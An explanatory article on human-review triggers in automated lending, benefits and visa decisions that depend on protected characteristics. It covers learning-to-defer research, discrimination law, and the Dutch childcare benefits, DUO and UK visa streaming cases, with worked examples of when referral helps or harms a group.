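# Human review triggered by protected characteristics, and the discrimination it can cause

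## What is an oversight trigger, and how does it come to depend on a protected characteristic?

An automated decision system uses information about a person to make or recommend a decision about them, such as whether a bank lends, a benefits office pays, or an insurer covers an operation. Some of these systems use machine learning, and others follow rules that officials wrote by hand. Many organisations send some cases to a member of staff instead of letting the system settle them all. The rule that picks those cases is an oversight trigger. Sending a case to a human reviewer is called referral, or deferral in the machine-learning literature.

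A trigger can depend on the amount of money at stake, the system's uncertainty, a request from the person concerned, or chance. It can also depend on who the person is. The law restricts unequal treatment based on certain traits, such as race, sex, age and disability, which are called protected characteristics. A group-based trigger uses one of these traits, or a close stand-in for one, as an input. Organisations have adopted group-based triggers both to check some people more closely and to protect people from a system that judges them badly, and either use can lead to discrimination.

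### From application to decision

In an invented case, a woman asks a bank for a loan of £8,000. She belongs to an ethnic minority in which many people are recent immigrants. She has a steady job, but her credit history in the country is only three years long. The bank's software converts her application form and credit report into numbers, such as her income, existing debts, months of credit history and missed payments. A model that the bank has fitted to the records of past borrowers uses these numbers to estimate the probability that she will repay, as a score between 0 and 1. Her score is 0.58.

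The score becomes a decision only when the bank adds a threshold. With a single threshold at 0.50, the bank approves her. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) describes the general form of a system with two thresholds, which refuses below the lower one, approves above the upper one, and outputs PASS between them so that a person decides. If the bank's thresholds are 0.40 and 0.70, her application goes to a loan officer. Let M be the model's decision, H the reviewer's, and s a switch that equals 1 when the system refers the case. The outcome is then (1 − s)M + sH, and the oversight trigger is the function that sets s.

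The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) against assuming that systems will pass unusual cases to a person unless they are designed to. A system may register high uncertainty and still continue because it has no mechanism for handing over the case. The EDPS gives the example of a welfare system that detects a conflict between income records and the income a claimant declared. A well-designed system would alert an official at that point and, where necessary, transfer control.

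One measure that helps in judging a trigger is the referral rate, the share of a group's cases that goes to a human reviewer. If the bank refers 300 of 1,000 minority applicants and 120 of 1,000 others, the rates are 30% and 12%. That gap does not prove that the trigger is group-based, which depends on its inputs rather than its results. Even if the trigger does not use ethnicity, minority applicants might be referred more often because more of them have short credit histories, which push their scores towards the middle of the range.

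The other measurement concerns error. A bank can wrongly refuse someone who would have repaid or wrongly approve someone who will not, and either error may be more common in one group than in another. A related property is calibration. A model is well calibrated if, among people with a score of 0.58, about 58% repay, and likewise for other scores. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Unequal Uncertainty*, a legal and technical study of referral under UK law, that a model can be well calibrated for the whole population but not within a group. Suppose that 1,000 past borrowers had scores of 0.58 and 580 of them repaid, so the model looks well calibrated. If 100 of those borrowers came from the applicant's ethnic group and 75 of them repaid, against 505 of the other 900, then the score is too low for her group.

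### What a reviewer can change

Human review takes three forms, and they differ in which outcomes the reviewer is able to alter.

Extra scrutiny applies to cases that the system would otherwise approve or leave alone. Suppose the applicant's score had been 0.74, enough for automatic approval, but a fraud flag sent her file to an investigator. At best, she would get the same loan some days later, but the investigator could instead refuse it or open an inquiry. An override is any decision by a reviewer that departs from the system's recommendation. The Open Risk Manual, an online reference work on risk management, calls a refusal of this kind a high-side override, in which a person rejects a case that the system placed within acceptable risk.

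A second look applies to cases that the system would refuse, so here the reviewer can only add approvals. If the score had been 0.35, an underwriter might have reread the file, noticed that a missed payment was a bank error, and approved the loan.

In a full handover, the human decides in place of the system, and the outcome can be better or worse for the applicant. At 0.58, the applicant would have received her loan under the single threshold of 0.50, but the loan officer may refuse it. Sargeant and colleagues describe the result as a two-track process, in which some people get a fast, consistent machine-assisted decision while others wait longer for one that depends on which officer picks up the file.

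Deployed systems do not always fit neatly into one form. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026) describes software for US health insurance that checks whether a proposed treatment meets the insurer's criteria. The software either recommends approval or escalates the case to a human; it cannot recommend refusal. This is close to a second look, because escalation cannot take away an approval that the software would have given. Escalation can still delay the decision, however, and if the software escalated one group's requests more often, members of that group would more often have to wait for a nurse's review instead of getting an immediate answer.

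The term "human review" doesn't show whom a trigger favours, because that depends on which decisions are reviewed. A rule that sends every approved applicant from one ethnic group to a human reviewer can only worsen that group's outcomes, while a rule that sends every refused applicant from the group can only improve them.

### How the characteristic gets into the trigger

Often a designer deliberately makes the trigger depend on a protected characteristic because of suspected fraud. A fraud team comes to believe that false applications come disproportionately from people of certain nationalities, and the designer adds nationality to the list of risk signs. The best-known example is the Dutch tax authority's childcare benefits model, which counted the lack of Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. A designer can reach much the same result without naming the trait by using a proxy, a variable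 that is not itself protected but largely reveals a protected characteristic. *Fair Lending — Appendix*, a guide for bank examiners from the US Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), gives the example of a lender who calls it too risky to lend "north of 110th Street". If the area north of that street is predominantly black and the area south of it white, examiners may reasonably read the remark as a reference to race.

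A designer may also write a protected characteristic into the trigger to protect people. The same guide covers what US lenders call a second review program. Before the bank confirms that it will refuse an applicant from a protected group, a reviewer compares the applicant's file with the approved files of similarly qualified people outside the group, to see whether the bank applied its standards evenly. The FDIC permits this as a safety net. However, the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Overrides and Second Review Process* warns that a subjective second review, without settled guidelines and cut-off scores, may itself produce unlawful disparities.

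Madras and colleagues built a more mathematical protective trigger, with a separate pair of thresholds for each of two groups. They drew 1,000 random combinations of the four thresholds and kept the one with the lowest loss, which combined inaccuracy with a penalty for unequal error rates between the groups. In the bank example, the officer might review scores from 0.40 to 0.70 for most applicants and from 0.30 to 0.80 for the woman's ethnic group. An applicant from her group who scored 0.74 would then go to the officer, while the system would decide automatically for most other applicants with the same score.

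Legislation can also create the link. For example, UK data protection law restricts significant, fully automated decisions based on special category data, the sensitive data listed in Article 9(1) of the GDPR. The list includes ethnic origin, health and religion but not sex, age or nationality. Suppose the bank invites applicants to explain missed payments, and the woman mentions an illness. If the model uses that note, the bank may have to involve a person in her decision, while an applicant with no illness to mention gets a fully automated one. The bank didn't intend to treat sick people differently, but it does so because only some files contain the sensitive data. If the model used everyone's ethnicity, the restriction would apply to every applicant.

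The remaining route does not require anyone to make a decision about groups. In older methods of training a model to refer cases, each referral carries a fixed penalty, so the model refers the cases where its own expected error is highest. Madras and colleagues replaced the fixed penalty with the reviewer's error on that case, and called the method learning to defer. The trained system refers a case when it predicts that the reviewer will do better than the model. Their example is a melanoma detector that performs poorly on an unpigmented form of the disease. If the doctor performs even worse on that form, the detector should make the prediction itself. Similarly, if reviewers are less reliable with one group of people, the system learns to refer fewer of that group's cases.

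They tested this with simulated reviewers on two real datasets, one of US criminal defendants and one of patients. Each reviewer was a second model with access to extra information. They reversed its predictions with 30% probability for one subgroup, which was defendants below the average age in the first dataset and male patients in the second. The trained system referred fewer cases from the subgroup for which the reviewer was unreliable and more from the other. Its inputs included defendants' age and patients' sex, so it could learn the pattern directly from a protected characteristic. When they instead simulated a reviewer with a strong bias between groups, the system offset the bias by referring the groups at different rates. Because the reviewers were artificial, these experiments show that a trigger can become group-based in this way, but not how often it happens in practice.

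Removing the protected column from the data does not reliably fix the problem. In the bank's case, months of domestic credit history would still partly indicate ethnicity. A system's reliability can also differ between groups even when it has no data on group membership. *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) studies how these differences interact with referral when the system has no demographic label at the time of decision.

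### The legal terms

EU and UK law distinguish direct from indirect discrimination. The Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2000/43/EC* (2000) defines direct discrimination as treating one person less favourably than another in a comparable situation on grounds of racial or ethnic origin. Britain's *Equality Act 2010* applies a similar test to a longer list of characteristics. The bank discriminates directly if two applicants have the same file and the same score of 0.74, and it sends one of them to a fraud investigator because of her ethnicity. Good reasons do not excuse direct discrimination, apart from narrow exceptions such as different treatment by age, which the *Equality Act 2010* allows an organisation to justify. The Directive does not cover differences of treatment based on nationality, which matters for triggers that single out foreigners.

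A neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful indirect discrimination unless the organisation can show that the rule is a proportionate way of pursuing a legitimate aim. Sargeant and colleagues take the case of a lender that hides the model's prediction from its staff whenever uncertainty exceeds a fixed level, so that an officer decides unaided. The level is the same for everybody, but groups that rarely appear in past lending data tend to receive more uncertain predictions. They argue that being diverted into a slower and less consistent process is a disadvantage in law even before anybody refuses a loan. They also think uncertainty is unlikely to be a close enough proxy for a protected characteristic to make this direct discrimination, since British courts have generally looked for an "exact correspondence" between the two, as with pregnancy and sex.

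The nearest US terms are disparate treatment and disparate impact. The FDIC's *Fair Lending Laws and Regulations* (2024) illustrates disparate treatment with two couples who applied for similar car loans, each with adverse information on their credit report. The lender in effect gave only the non-minority couple a second look. It discussed the report with them, learned that a court had cancelled a judgment against them, and made the loan. It refused the minority couple without such a conversation. The textbook chapter *Understanding United States anti-discrimination law* equates disparate treatment with intentional discrimination, but the FDIC requires no proof of prejudice, or of any conscious intention beyond the difference in treatment itself. The FDIC adds that such differences are more likely among applicants who are neither clearly qualified nor clearly unqualified, because lenders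 have more discretion over them. These are the applicants sent to human review when a system refers cases that fall between two thresholds.

A neutral practice has a disparate impact when it disadvantages a protected group more than others without sufficient justification. The FDIC gives the example of a lender that makes no home loans under $60,000, which disproportionately excludes minority applicants. A bank could produce a similar pattern by approving larger loans automatically and putting smaller ones in a slow manual queue. In employment cases, according to the textbook chapter, the claimant usually shows the disparity first, the defendant then offers a business justification, and the claimant can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative. For credit, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed disparate impact from its regulation under the Equal Credit Opportunity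 Act, effective July 21, 2026, although Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), a law firm's briefing, notes that courts may not agree with the Bureau's reading.

### Why the characteristic is hard to use and hard to leave out

The bank can see that its model underrates the woman's ethnic group only by sorting past borrowers by ethnicity. The problem isn't visible in the pooled figure of 580 repayments out of 1,000. The bank would also need to know applicants' ethnicity to apply the obvious remedies, which are widening the referral band for her group or reviewing each of the group's refusals a second time. Madras and colleagues likewise assume that each person's group is known when they penalise unequal error rates.

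Yet courts and legislators have restricted the use of this variable more tightly than any other. If referral brings the woman delay, or an officer who judges her group more harshly than the model does, the bank has treated her less favourably because of her ethnicity. If referral helps her, an applicant from another group with the same score can object that nobody reviewed his file. A good motive does little to protect the bank in either case. Sargeant and colleagues quote the British judge Lady Hale as saying that, however benign the motives, "the law admits of no defence" to direct discrimination.

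Their own analysis runs into this difficulty. They list separate thresholds for separate groups among the less discriminatory alternatives that a lender should consider before withholding uncertain predictions. A lender that did this would replace a neutral rule, which it could try to justify, with one that openly uses the protected characteristic and may be almost impossible to justify. The FDIC allows a bank to give refused minority applicants a second review, but it treats a statement that the programme applies different standards on behalf of a racial group as overt evidence of disparate treatment. A bank can avoid that risk by leaving ethnicity out altogether, but then the woman's score stays at 0.58 even though three in four people like her repaid.

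## Who has been singled out for human checks, and what happened to them?

The best-documented group-based triggers come from government agencies looking for fraud or immigration abuse. Most led to extra scrutiny from which the person under review had nothing to gain.

### The Dutch childcare benefits model

The Dutch state pays part of parents' formal childcare costs. About 583,000 households received this benefit when the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, investigated how the tax authority's benefits office used applicants' nationality. The office paid the benefit in advance and settled the exact amount later, so it had a reason to look for incorrect applications before paying.

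From 2013 the office used a risk classification model for this purpose. The model scored each application on several indicators, including whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. *Xenophobic Machines*, an investigation by the human rights organisation Amnesty International, found that this indicator raised the risk scores of applicants without Dutch citizenship, according to DutchNews.nl's *Tax office algorithm led to racial profiling* (2021). Citizenship did not settle a case on its own, but a parent without it could score above the cut-off for review when a Dutch parent with an otherwise identical application scored below it.

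An official examined the highest-scoring applications, could ask the parents for more evidence, and decided how much they should get. The office paid these parents only after that review, so they had to wait even if their application was entirely correct. The system paid lower-scoring parents automatically.

Amnesty also found that these officials received no information about why the model had given a case a high score. They did not know whether the cause was an implausible number of childcare hours or the applicant's citizenship. An official who could see that citizenship had raised the score might have discounted it or complained about it. Instead, officials knew only that the model had given the case a high score, and they could look for a problem anywhere in the file. Parents who asked what was wrong with their application often could not find out either.

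The Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme (State Commission against Discrimination and Racism), an advisory body set up partly in response to the benefits affair, describes the political setting in *Principes voor profilering* (2026). In early 2013 the "Bulgarian fraud", in which a few criminal organisations had used false addresses to obtain benefits, caused an outcry in the Netherlands. That May the state secretary for finance announced nine measures, one of which was to withhold advance payments where the risk of fraud was higher. A new law that year widened the meaning of fraud in social security to include culpable failures to provide information. People who had made a mistake on a form could then count as fraudsters, which made referral dangerous for honest parents whose paperwork was not in order.

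In the wider affair, the benefits office wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters or reclaimed far more than they owed, and many fell into serious debt. The model flagged only some of these parents. Others came under suspicion because the office was investigating a childcare agency they used, and under strict recovery rules the office then demanded back a whole year's benefit over small errors. The total therefore does not show how many parents an official reviewed because of their citizenship. The State Commission makes the narrower claim that profiling by nationality, including dual nationality, affected how often and how intensively the office checked parents and reclaimed their money.

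In July 2020 the data protection authority judged the use of nationality in the model unlawful and discriminatory, and the benefits office shut the model down that month. The data protection authority later fined the tax authority €2.75 million for this and two other uses of nationality data (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2021). The state secretary for finance confirmed in a letter to parliament that she had accepted the data protection authority's conclusions (Tweede Kamer, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën*, 2021). The Dutch government had already resigned over the wider affair in January 2021.

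### The UK visa streaming tool

An official decided every UK visa application, but from 2015 a Home Office streaming tool determined how closely the official checked it. The tool rated applications green, amber or red, based partly on the applicant's nationality. The Home Office kept an unpublished list of nationalities it regarded as higher risk. Green applications received a light check, while red ones received a longer, more sceptical check and were much more likely to be refused.

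The caseworkers could see the colour, unlike the Dutch officials, who had to guess at the reason for a referral. But the colour gave them only a conclusion, which was little help in working out whether anything in the file supported it. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, and Foxglove, a group that brings legal cases about technology, also objected that the tool's ratings could be self-confirming. If officials examine applications from one nationality more suspiciously, they will refuse more of them, and those refusals then become evidence that the nationality is high risk.

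The charity asked the High Court to review the tool. In August 2020, before the court heard the case, the Home Office announced that it would withdraw the tool, redesign the process, and not use nationality for streaming in the meantime. It did not accept the allegations, and the case ended without a ruling on whether the tool was lawful. The Home Office was issuing about three million visas a year at the time, but it did not disclose how many applicants had received a red rating because of their nationality.

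### Neutral criteria at the Dutch student finance agency

The Dutch student finance agency, DUO, had no citizenship field or list of nationalities to delete, but its checks still fell mainly on students with a migration background.

DUO pays a larger grant to students who live away from their parents. From 2012 to 2023, it used a scoring system to choose whom to investigate for claiming the larger grant while living at home. Amnesty International's *Profiled Without Protection*, published in November 2024, lists the system's three inputs as type of education, age, and distance from the parents' address. Students in vocational education automatically scored higher than students at universities, and those on the lowest vocational levels scored highest. Younger students and those who lived closer to their parents also scored higher.

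DUO's caseworkers then made their own selection, using further criteria such as whether a student lived alone or in student housing, and how large the home was for the number of people registered there. They had no concrete sign that a particular student was cheating. Inspectors visited the selected students' homes unannounced or questioned the neighbours. A student could lose the larger grant, have to repay what DUO had already paid, and receive a fine. The law had also lowered the standard of proof DUO had to meet.

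Outside researchers commissioned by the education minister and DUO found that all three inputs correlated with ethnic origin. Students with a non-European migration background were more likely to be placed in the high-risk categories and less likely to be placed in the low-risk one. The caseworkers' criteria probably correlated with origin too, so the human stage did not offset the skew in the scores and may have added to it. The system's designers had relied on what they called experience and "common sense", and DUO never evaluated the result. Students' lawyers and some DUO employees raised concerns about bias, which DUO did not investigate properly.

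The minister halted the system in June 2023 after media reports of discrimination, and the government apologised in March 2024 for having "indirectly discriminated". That October a district court annulled a decision to withdraw one student's grant because DUO had selected the student with a discriminatory profile. The following month the minister announced that DUO would reverse every decision that rested on the system and compensate the more than 10,000 students affected, at a cost of about €61 million. Because the government had accepted that the selection was discriminatory, it gave refunds regardless of whether the investigations had found that a student really lived away from home.

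Amnesty considers the apology incomplete because the government admitted indirect discrimination by origin but did not acknowledge that scoring vocational students as riskier also discriminated against them by social and economic position. The minister had meanwhile announced plans to rebuild and reintroduce the "risk-based" approach.

### What a referral costs

Some of the harm in these cases, such as debt from a false accusation of fraud, came from wrong final decisions, and a better reviewer might have prevented it. Other harm falls on everyone who is referred, including people the reviewer clears. The Dutch parents waited for money they needed to pay for childcare. When a DUO inspector turned up unannounced to check whether a student lived at an address, the visit intruded on the student's home even if the student did live there, and the neighbours now knew that the authorities had doubts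 about the student.

Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) lists psychological distress, stigma, delayed benefits and a loss of trust in institutions among the effects of being profiled. Its more severe examples are eviction, imprisonment, detention and deportation. Its central point about human review is that by the time an official looks at the case, the agency has already treated the person as a suspect because they resemble other people. A favourable decision ends the suspicion but does not undo the unequal treatment.

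The State Commission adds that these burdens accumulate. Benefits offices, municipalities and the police all select people for checks, often from the same groups. An agency may see its own check as a small inconvenience, but the same family may also get questions from the tax authority and the municipality that year, and no agency sees the whole pattern.

However, there is little evidence about people whom reviewers cleared. Amnesty did not investigate individual cases for its 2026 report and relied on earlier research. For the DUO briefing, it interviewed five former students, who all said that DUO had wrongly accused them. One of them, Maureen, was disappointed that the government seemed to be tackling discrimination in schools while DUO, a large government organisation, did not look into it seriously. People who were checked and then received their money have less reason to hire a lawyer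 or contact a campaign group, so the harm these checks cause them is probably under-reported.

### The agencies' case for profiling

Agencies that use risk profiles don't have enough staff to check everyone who uses a scheme, so they look where they expect to find the most errors. The State Commission points out that politicians push them to do this by demanding lower costs, faster service and tougher action against fraud. According to Amnesty International, supporters also argue that profiles make selection more objective and consistent than relying on each official's hunches.

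An invented example shows why the argument for profiling appeals to managers. Suppose 100,000 people claim a benefit, 2% of the claims are wrong, and the agency can check 1,000. If it picks claimants at random, it will find about 20 wrong claims. Now suppose 10,000 of the claimants are foreign nationals and 6% of their claims are wrong. If the agency checks only foreign nationals, it will find about 60. To find 60 at random, it would have to check about 3,000 people, including 2,940 whose claims were correct, compared with 940 under the profile.

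But the people it troubles are all foreign nationals. Each foreign national now has a one in ten chance of being checked, and citizens are never checked. Random selection would have given everyone a one in a hundred chance. Of the foreign nationals the agency checks, 94% have made a correct claim. Citizens make 1,400 of the 2,000 wrong claims, and they can be confident that the agency will not check them.

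The example also assumes that the 6% is known, but an agency rarely has a reliable figure like that. Suppose two groups of 10,000 claimants each have an error rate of 5%, and that for years the agency has checked 3,000 people in one group and 1,000 in the other. Its files will contain 150 wrong claims from the first group and 50 from the second. Dividing by the number of checks shows that the rates are equal. But a model trained on the list of past offenders, without accounting for who was checked, will rate the first group as three times as risky and send still more of its members to the inspectors. Amnesty adds that the files often record mistakes in claims rather than fraud, and that the agency then uses those mistakes as a proxy for fraud.

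According to the State Commission, agencies often justify profiling as more effective than random checks, but this advantage can by no means always be demonstrated. Amnesty objects to the comparison itself, because finding more wrong claims per check does not show that fraud has fallen, and reducing fraud was the reason for the unequal treatment.

Amnesty describes risk profiling as close to pseudoscience, but its scientific case is less settled than that. It surveyed 133 peer-reviewed publications from 1965 to 2026, sought out some with more positive findings, and concluded that whether profiling works as a policy is "at best, subject to debate". The lack of published evaluations is a good reason to distrust the agencies' claims, but it does not prove that every profile performs badly. Better data would not end the dispute, because Amnesty also holds that a higher detection rate could never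 justify treating marginalised groups differently. Someone who accepts that would reject the profile in the first example even if the 6% were exactly right.

### Calls for a ban, and the government's reply

In June 2026 Amnesty called on all states to prohibit risk profiling in law enforcement, migration and social security. The ban would cover simple rules written by officials as well as machine learning, so an agency couldn't escape it by replacing a model with a checklist. It would apply even if a human makes the final decision. Besides the argument about timing, Amnesty argues that checks on a group produce records that seem to justify more checks, and that reviewers tend to defer to the system. In other fields it asks for safeguards instead of a ban.

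This is stricter than Amnesty International's position on DUO. In 2024 Amnesty wanted regulation to start from "prohibited, unless", with an exception for an agency that could guarantee equal treatment and protect people's other rights. By 2026 it had concluded that no agency could do so in these three fields.

A month before Amnesty, the State Commission took a similar position but set conditions under which profiling could continue. It advised the Dutch government to stop its current data-driven profiling, prevent it from spreading further, and use random checks or checks of everybody instead. If the government continues anyway, the Commission said, it should test each system in advance, show that it has no discriminatory effect, and keep monitoring it. NL Times' *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt* (2026) describes the advice as a temporary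 halt until safeguards are in place. The Commission conceded that stopping would have major consequences for the agencies. It also did not object to collecting data on ethnicity as such. With people's consent, such data can reveal inequality and help reduce it, which profiling for fraud does not do.

A Dutch working group on national guidelines for profiling algorithms disagreed about whether an agency could justify using criteria that look neutral but affect an ethnic group more heavily, as DUO's did. The majority held that an agency could in theory. Amnesty, Bits of Freedom and Controle Alt Delete replied that in practice no justification exists for risk profiling by the government, and that the guidelines should not leave the possibility open.

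It is also hard to tell how many triggers a halt would affect, because Dutch agencies often decide for themselves whether to enter a system in the public algorithm register and how risky to call it. In 2025 the foundation Algorithm Audit found that the government had rated only 13 of 370 algorithms as high risk, and criticised that assessment. People who suspect discrimination also have limited options, because the Dutch equal treatment act does not cover most one-sided acts of government, such as choosing someone for a check. The act does cover racial discrimination in social security, which allowed the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights to handle dozens of complaints about childcare benefits. In March 2026 the interior minister announced that he would start work on extending the act.

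The government has not yet answered the call for a halt. The State Commission repeated the advice in its final report on 8 June 2026 and named DUO as an example of what to stop, according to Advalvas' *‘Stop met DUO-achtige opsporing van fraude’* (2026). The interior minister, Pieter Heerma, responded by urging public bodies to sign up for the State Commission's "discrimination test", designed to help them find risks in their own work, as Nieuws.nl's *Heerma roept overheden op tot discriminatietoets* (2026) reported. An agency can take this test without giving up its profiles. Two days later, the member of parliament Beckerman (2026) proposed in *Motie van het lid Beckerman* that the government carry out the profiling recommendations.

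Heerma told parliament that he would address the profiling advice in a single response to the final report. According to the Eerste Kamer's *Gesprek over tegengaan discriminatie en racisme* (2026), the Senate's home affairs committee invited the State Commission's former members in September and asked what had become of their recommendations. Their former vice-chair, Mirko Noordegraaf, said that organisations do change their policies after taking the discrimination test, but that it ought to be somewhat more compulsory. The interior ministry's progress letter of 14 October, *Voortgangsbrief discriminatie en racisme oktober 2026* (Ministerie van BZK, 2026), still discussed the response under planning.

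## When does sending a group to human review help that group, and when does it harm it?

Unlike the Dutch fraud checks, a full handover can help the group it picks out. It helps if the reviewers make fewer mistakes about the group's members than the model does.

### The break-even rule

Let m be the model's error rate on the cases a trigger would refer from a group, and let h be the reviewers' error rate on the same cases. Review reduces the group's errors if h is below m. Review also takes staff time, so an organisation that counts this cost needs a larger improvement. If c is the cost of one review, measured in errors, review is worthwhile only if h + c < m. For example, a bank that would pay for up to 50 reviews to prevent one error has a c of 0.02. If its model errs on 10% of the referred cases, review is worthwhile only if its loan officers err on fewer than 8% of them.

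In *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026) state that a case should be referred to the expert if the model's expected loss on it exceeds the expert's by at least a threshold c. They call this Chow's rule, after a 1970 paper on when a classifier should decline to answer.

Sending a whole group to human review can harm it even when sending only some of its cases would help. Suppose the officers err on 12% of a group's cases and the model on 10%. Sending every case to the officers would harm the group. But among applicants who score close to the threshold, the model might be wrong 40% of the time and the officers only 25%. Referring only those applicants would help the group.

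The type of error matters too. An officer who refuses nearly everybody will make very few wrong approvals, and may have a low overall error rate in a group where most applicants would default, but the members who would have repaid are still worse off. To find out whether referral helps those members, the bank has to compare wrong refusals separately.

Reviewers can do better than a good model when they have relevant information that the model doesn't use. In *To Ask or Not to Ask*, Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues (2025) give the example of doctors assessing acute gastrointestinal bleeding, who may consider whether a patient takes anticoagulants. The standard nine-variable score leaves this out.

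However, handing a decision entirely to a person also discards the model's information. Pugnana and colleagues show this with a task that has four possible answers, determined by two yes-or-no facts. The model receives one fact and the human expert knows the other, so each is right half the time, and no rule for choosing between them can do better. A model that also receives the expert's fact is right every time. If a bank's officers know useful things about a group's finances, the group may therefore gain more if the officers supply those facts to the model than if they make the decision themselves.

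### Why training for accuracy can produce a group-based trigger

Learning to defer builds the break-even rule into training, because the loss that training minimises includes the reviewer's errors on referred cases and, optionally, a penalty for each referral. Whether a reviewer will be right about a particular applicant can't be known in advance, so the system uses whatever inputs help to predict it. Suppose the model errs on 10% of cases in every age group, while reviewers err on 15% of younger applicants and 5% of older ones. If nothing else in the file helps to predict these errors, the most accurate system refers every older applicant and no younger ones, even though the designer never asked for different treatment by age. Age would stop affecting referrals only if the reviewers' errors did not vary with it, or if other inputs already accounted for the difference.

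Madras and colleagues prove that if a reviewer has the same loss on every case, learning to defer is equivalent to the older method with a fixed penalty per referral. In that case, group membership can affect referral only through the model's own errors.

One simulation used reviewers who were unreliable for one subgroup. Its main test gave fairness no weight, so referral rates differed between subgroups only because the system was optimised for accuracy. The reviewers were less accurate overall than the model, but the best combinations of the two were more accurate than either alone. The most accurate systems also had the highest accuracy for their worst-served subgroup, so the gain did not come at that subgroup's expense. However, the simulated reviewers' extra errors were random and occurred at a steady rate, which makes them easier to learn than the habits of real staff.

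Madras and colleagues did not use their simpler system for this test because it chose referrals from the model's score alone. Such a system cannot distinguish two applicants with the same score, even if reviewers are much better at judging one of them. Referring cases by score alone keeps group membership from directly affecting referral, but it will send more cases to reviewers who handle them badly.

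Withholding the group label at the time of decision is a weaker barrier to sorting people by group. The system in *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation* uses labels such as sex only in training, and routes each image to a model specialised in one group, to a clinician, or to a combination. In a test on skin images, with the system set to leave about half the work to its models, roughly 70% of the images sent to a sex-specific model went to the one for the patient's sex. The system had apparently picked up some information about sex from the images. The clinicians were simulated, so the test doesn't show how the routing would work in a hospital.

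### 200 second looks for 600 wrong refusals

Reviewers usually have time to give only some refusals a second look. Suppose a lender receives applications from 10,000 people who would repay, 8,000 in group A and 2,000 in group B. Its model wrongly refuses 400 people in A (5%) and 200 in B (10%). The lender has enough staff to review 200 refusals, and reviewers reverse 40% of the wrong refusals they see. For now, the example leaves out applicants who would not repay.

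| Who gets the 200 second looks | Reversal rate, A / B | A still wrongly refused | B still wrongly refused | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 5% | 10% | 600 |
| Only B | 40% / 40% | 5% | 6% | 520 |
| Random choice | 40% / 40% | 4.3% | 8.7% | 520 |
| Only A | 40% / 40% | 4% | 10% | 520 |
| Only B | 40% / 15% | 5% | 8.5% | 570 |
| Random choice | 40% / 15% | 4.3% | 9.5% | 537 |
| Only A | 40% / 15% | 4% | 10% | 520 |

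When reviewers are equally good with both groups, reviewing only group B nearly closes the gap, because B receives all 80 corrections. Choosing the same number of cases at random would correct just as many errors in total, since each review has the same 40% chance of correcting a mistake.

Now suppose reviewers reverse only 15% of B's wrong refusals, which might be because they are suspicious of the group or because its files contain little that could change their minds. Reviewing only B then corrects 30 errors instead of 80. B is still better off than under random choice, since a review cannot take away an approval, but 33 more people in total remain wrongly refused than under random choice. Reviewing only B would be the better choice only if the lender regarded a wrong refusal in B as more than about 2.7 times as bad as one in A (40 divided by 15).

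A lender that wanted only to minimise errors would do the opposite and give all 200 second looks to A. Pugnana and colleagues prove that, with a limited budget, the best policy is to ask for human input where it is expected to reduce the loss most, which here is in group A. This trigger is also group-based, and it gives no help to B, the group that the model treats worse, because the reviewers treat B worse too. Referring fewer of B's cases could have protected its members from those reviewers in a full handover, but with second looks it leaves them with the model's refusals.

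A lender that sends only group B to human review also cannot assume that the 40% will stay the same. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) found that its 226 participants were less accurate when the set of cases referred to them was lopsided.

### The same reviewers, checking approvals

Suppose the lender instead uses extra scrutiny and sends reviewers the 1,800 qualified members of B whom the model approved. If the reviewers wrongly refuse 4% of these applicants, they add 72 errors to the existing 200, and B's wrong refusal rate rises from 10% to 13.6%. Better reviewers would add fewer errors, but even perfect reviewers could not bring the rate below 10%.

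When reviewers decide every case in group B, they can correct the model's wrong refusals, but they can also wrongly refuse people it approved. If they reverse 40% of the wrong refusals and wrongly refuse 4% of the people the model approved, they leave 120 + 72 = 192 errors, or 9.6%, slightly below the model's 10%. The lender has then paid for 2,000 reviews to prevent eight errors, whereas the 200 second looks prevented 80. If the reviewers reverse only 15% of the wrong refusals, the handover leaves 242 errors, or 12.1%, and the group would have been better off with the model alone.

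Economists have found a similar contrast in how people allocate their attention. In *Attention Discrimination*, Bartoš, Bauer and colleagues (2013) answered Czech job and flat advertisements as fictitious applicants whose names suggested they were from the ethnic majority, the Roma minority or an Asian minority. Each email linked to a CV or personal website, so the researchers could record whether the employer or landlord opened it.

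Landlords invited 78% of applicants with majority names to a viewing, against 41% of those with minority names, but were more likely to open the minority applicants' websites. Employers invited 13% of applicants with majority names to an interview, 8% of those with Roma names and 5% of those with Asian names. They were least likely to open the CVs of applicants with Asian names. In a version of the study from the following year, Bartoš, Bauer and colleagues (2014) report that minority names reduced employers' efforts to inspect CVs in both countries they studied.

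They argue that because reading takes effort, people read when it might change their decision. A landlord who accepts most applicants reads to find a reason to refuse somebody, while an employer who rejects most reads to find a reason to invite somebody. Minority applicants therefore got more attention where it was likely to harm them and less where it could help. The experiments show that the applicant's name affected how much people read, but not how many refusals resulted from the reading.

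### The case for a protective trigger

*Resolving the Disparate Impact of Uncertainty* (Reich, 2021) explains why a model may wrongly refuse more members of a disadvantaged group even if it is well calibrated within each group and never sees group membership. With limited information, a model scores people closer to the average for applicants who look similar on paper. This lowers creditworthy people's scores more in a group with a lower average ability to repay.

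In Reich's model, an applicant whose true repayment ability is a can expect a score of (1 − γ)μ + γa, where μ is the average ability in the applicant's group and γ is the share of the variation in ability that the score captures. In one of Reich's illustrations, the two groups have averages of 0 and −1, and γ is 0.5 for both. An applicant with an ability of 1 can then expect a score of 0.5 in the first group but 0 in the second. If the lender learns enough about the second group to raise its γ to 0.8, the same applicant's expected score there rises to 0.6, without the lender relaxing its standard for anyone.

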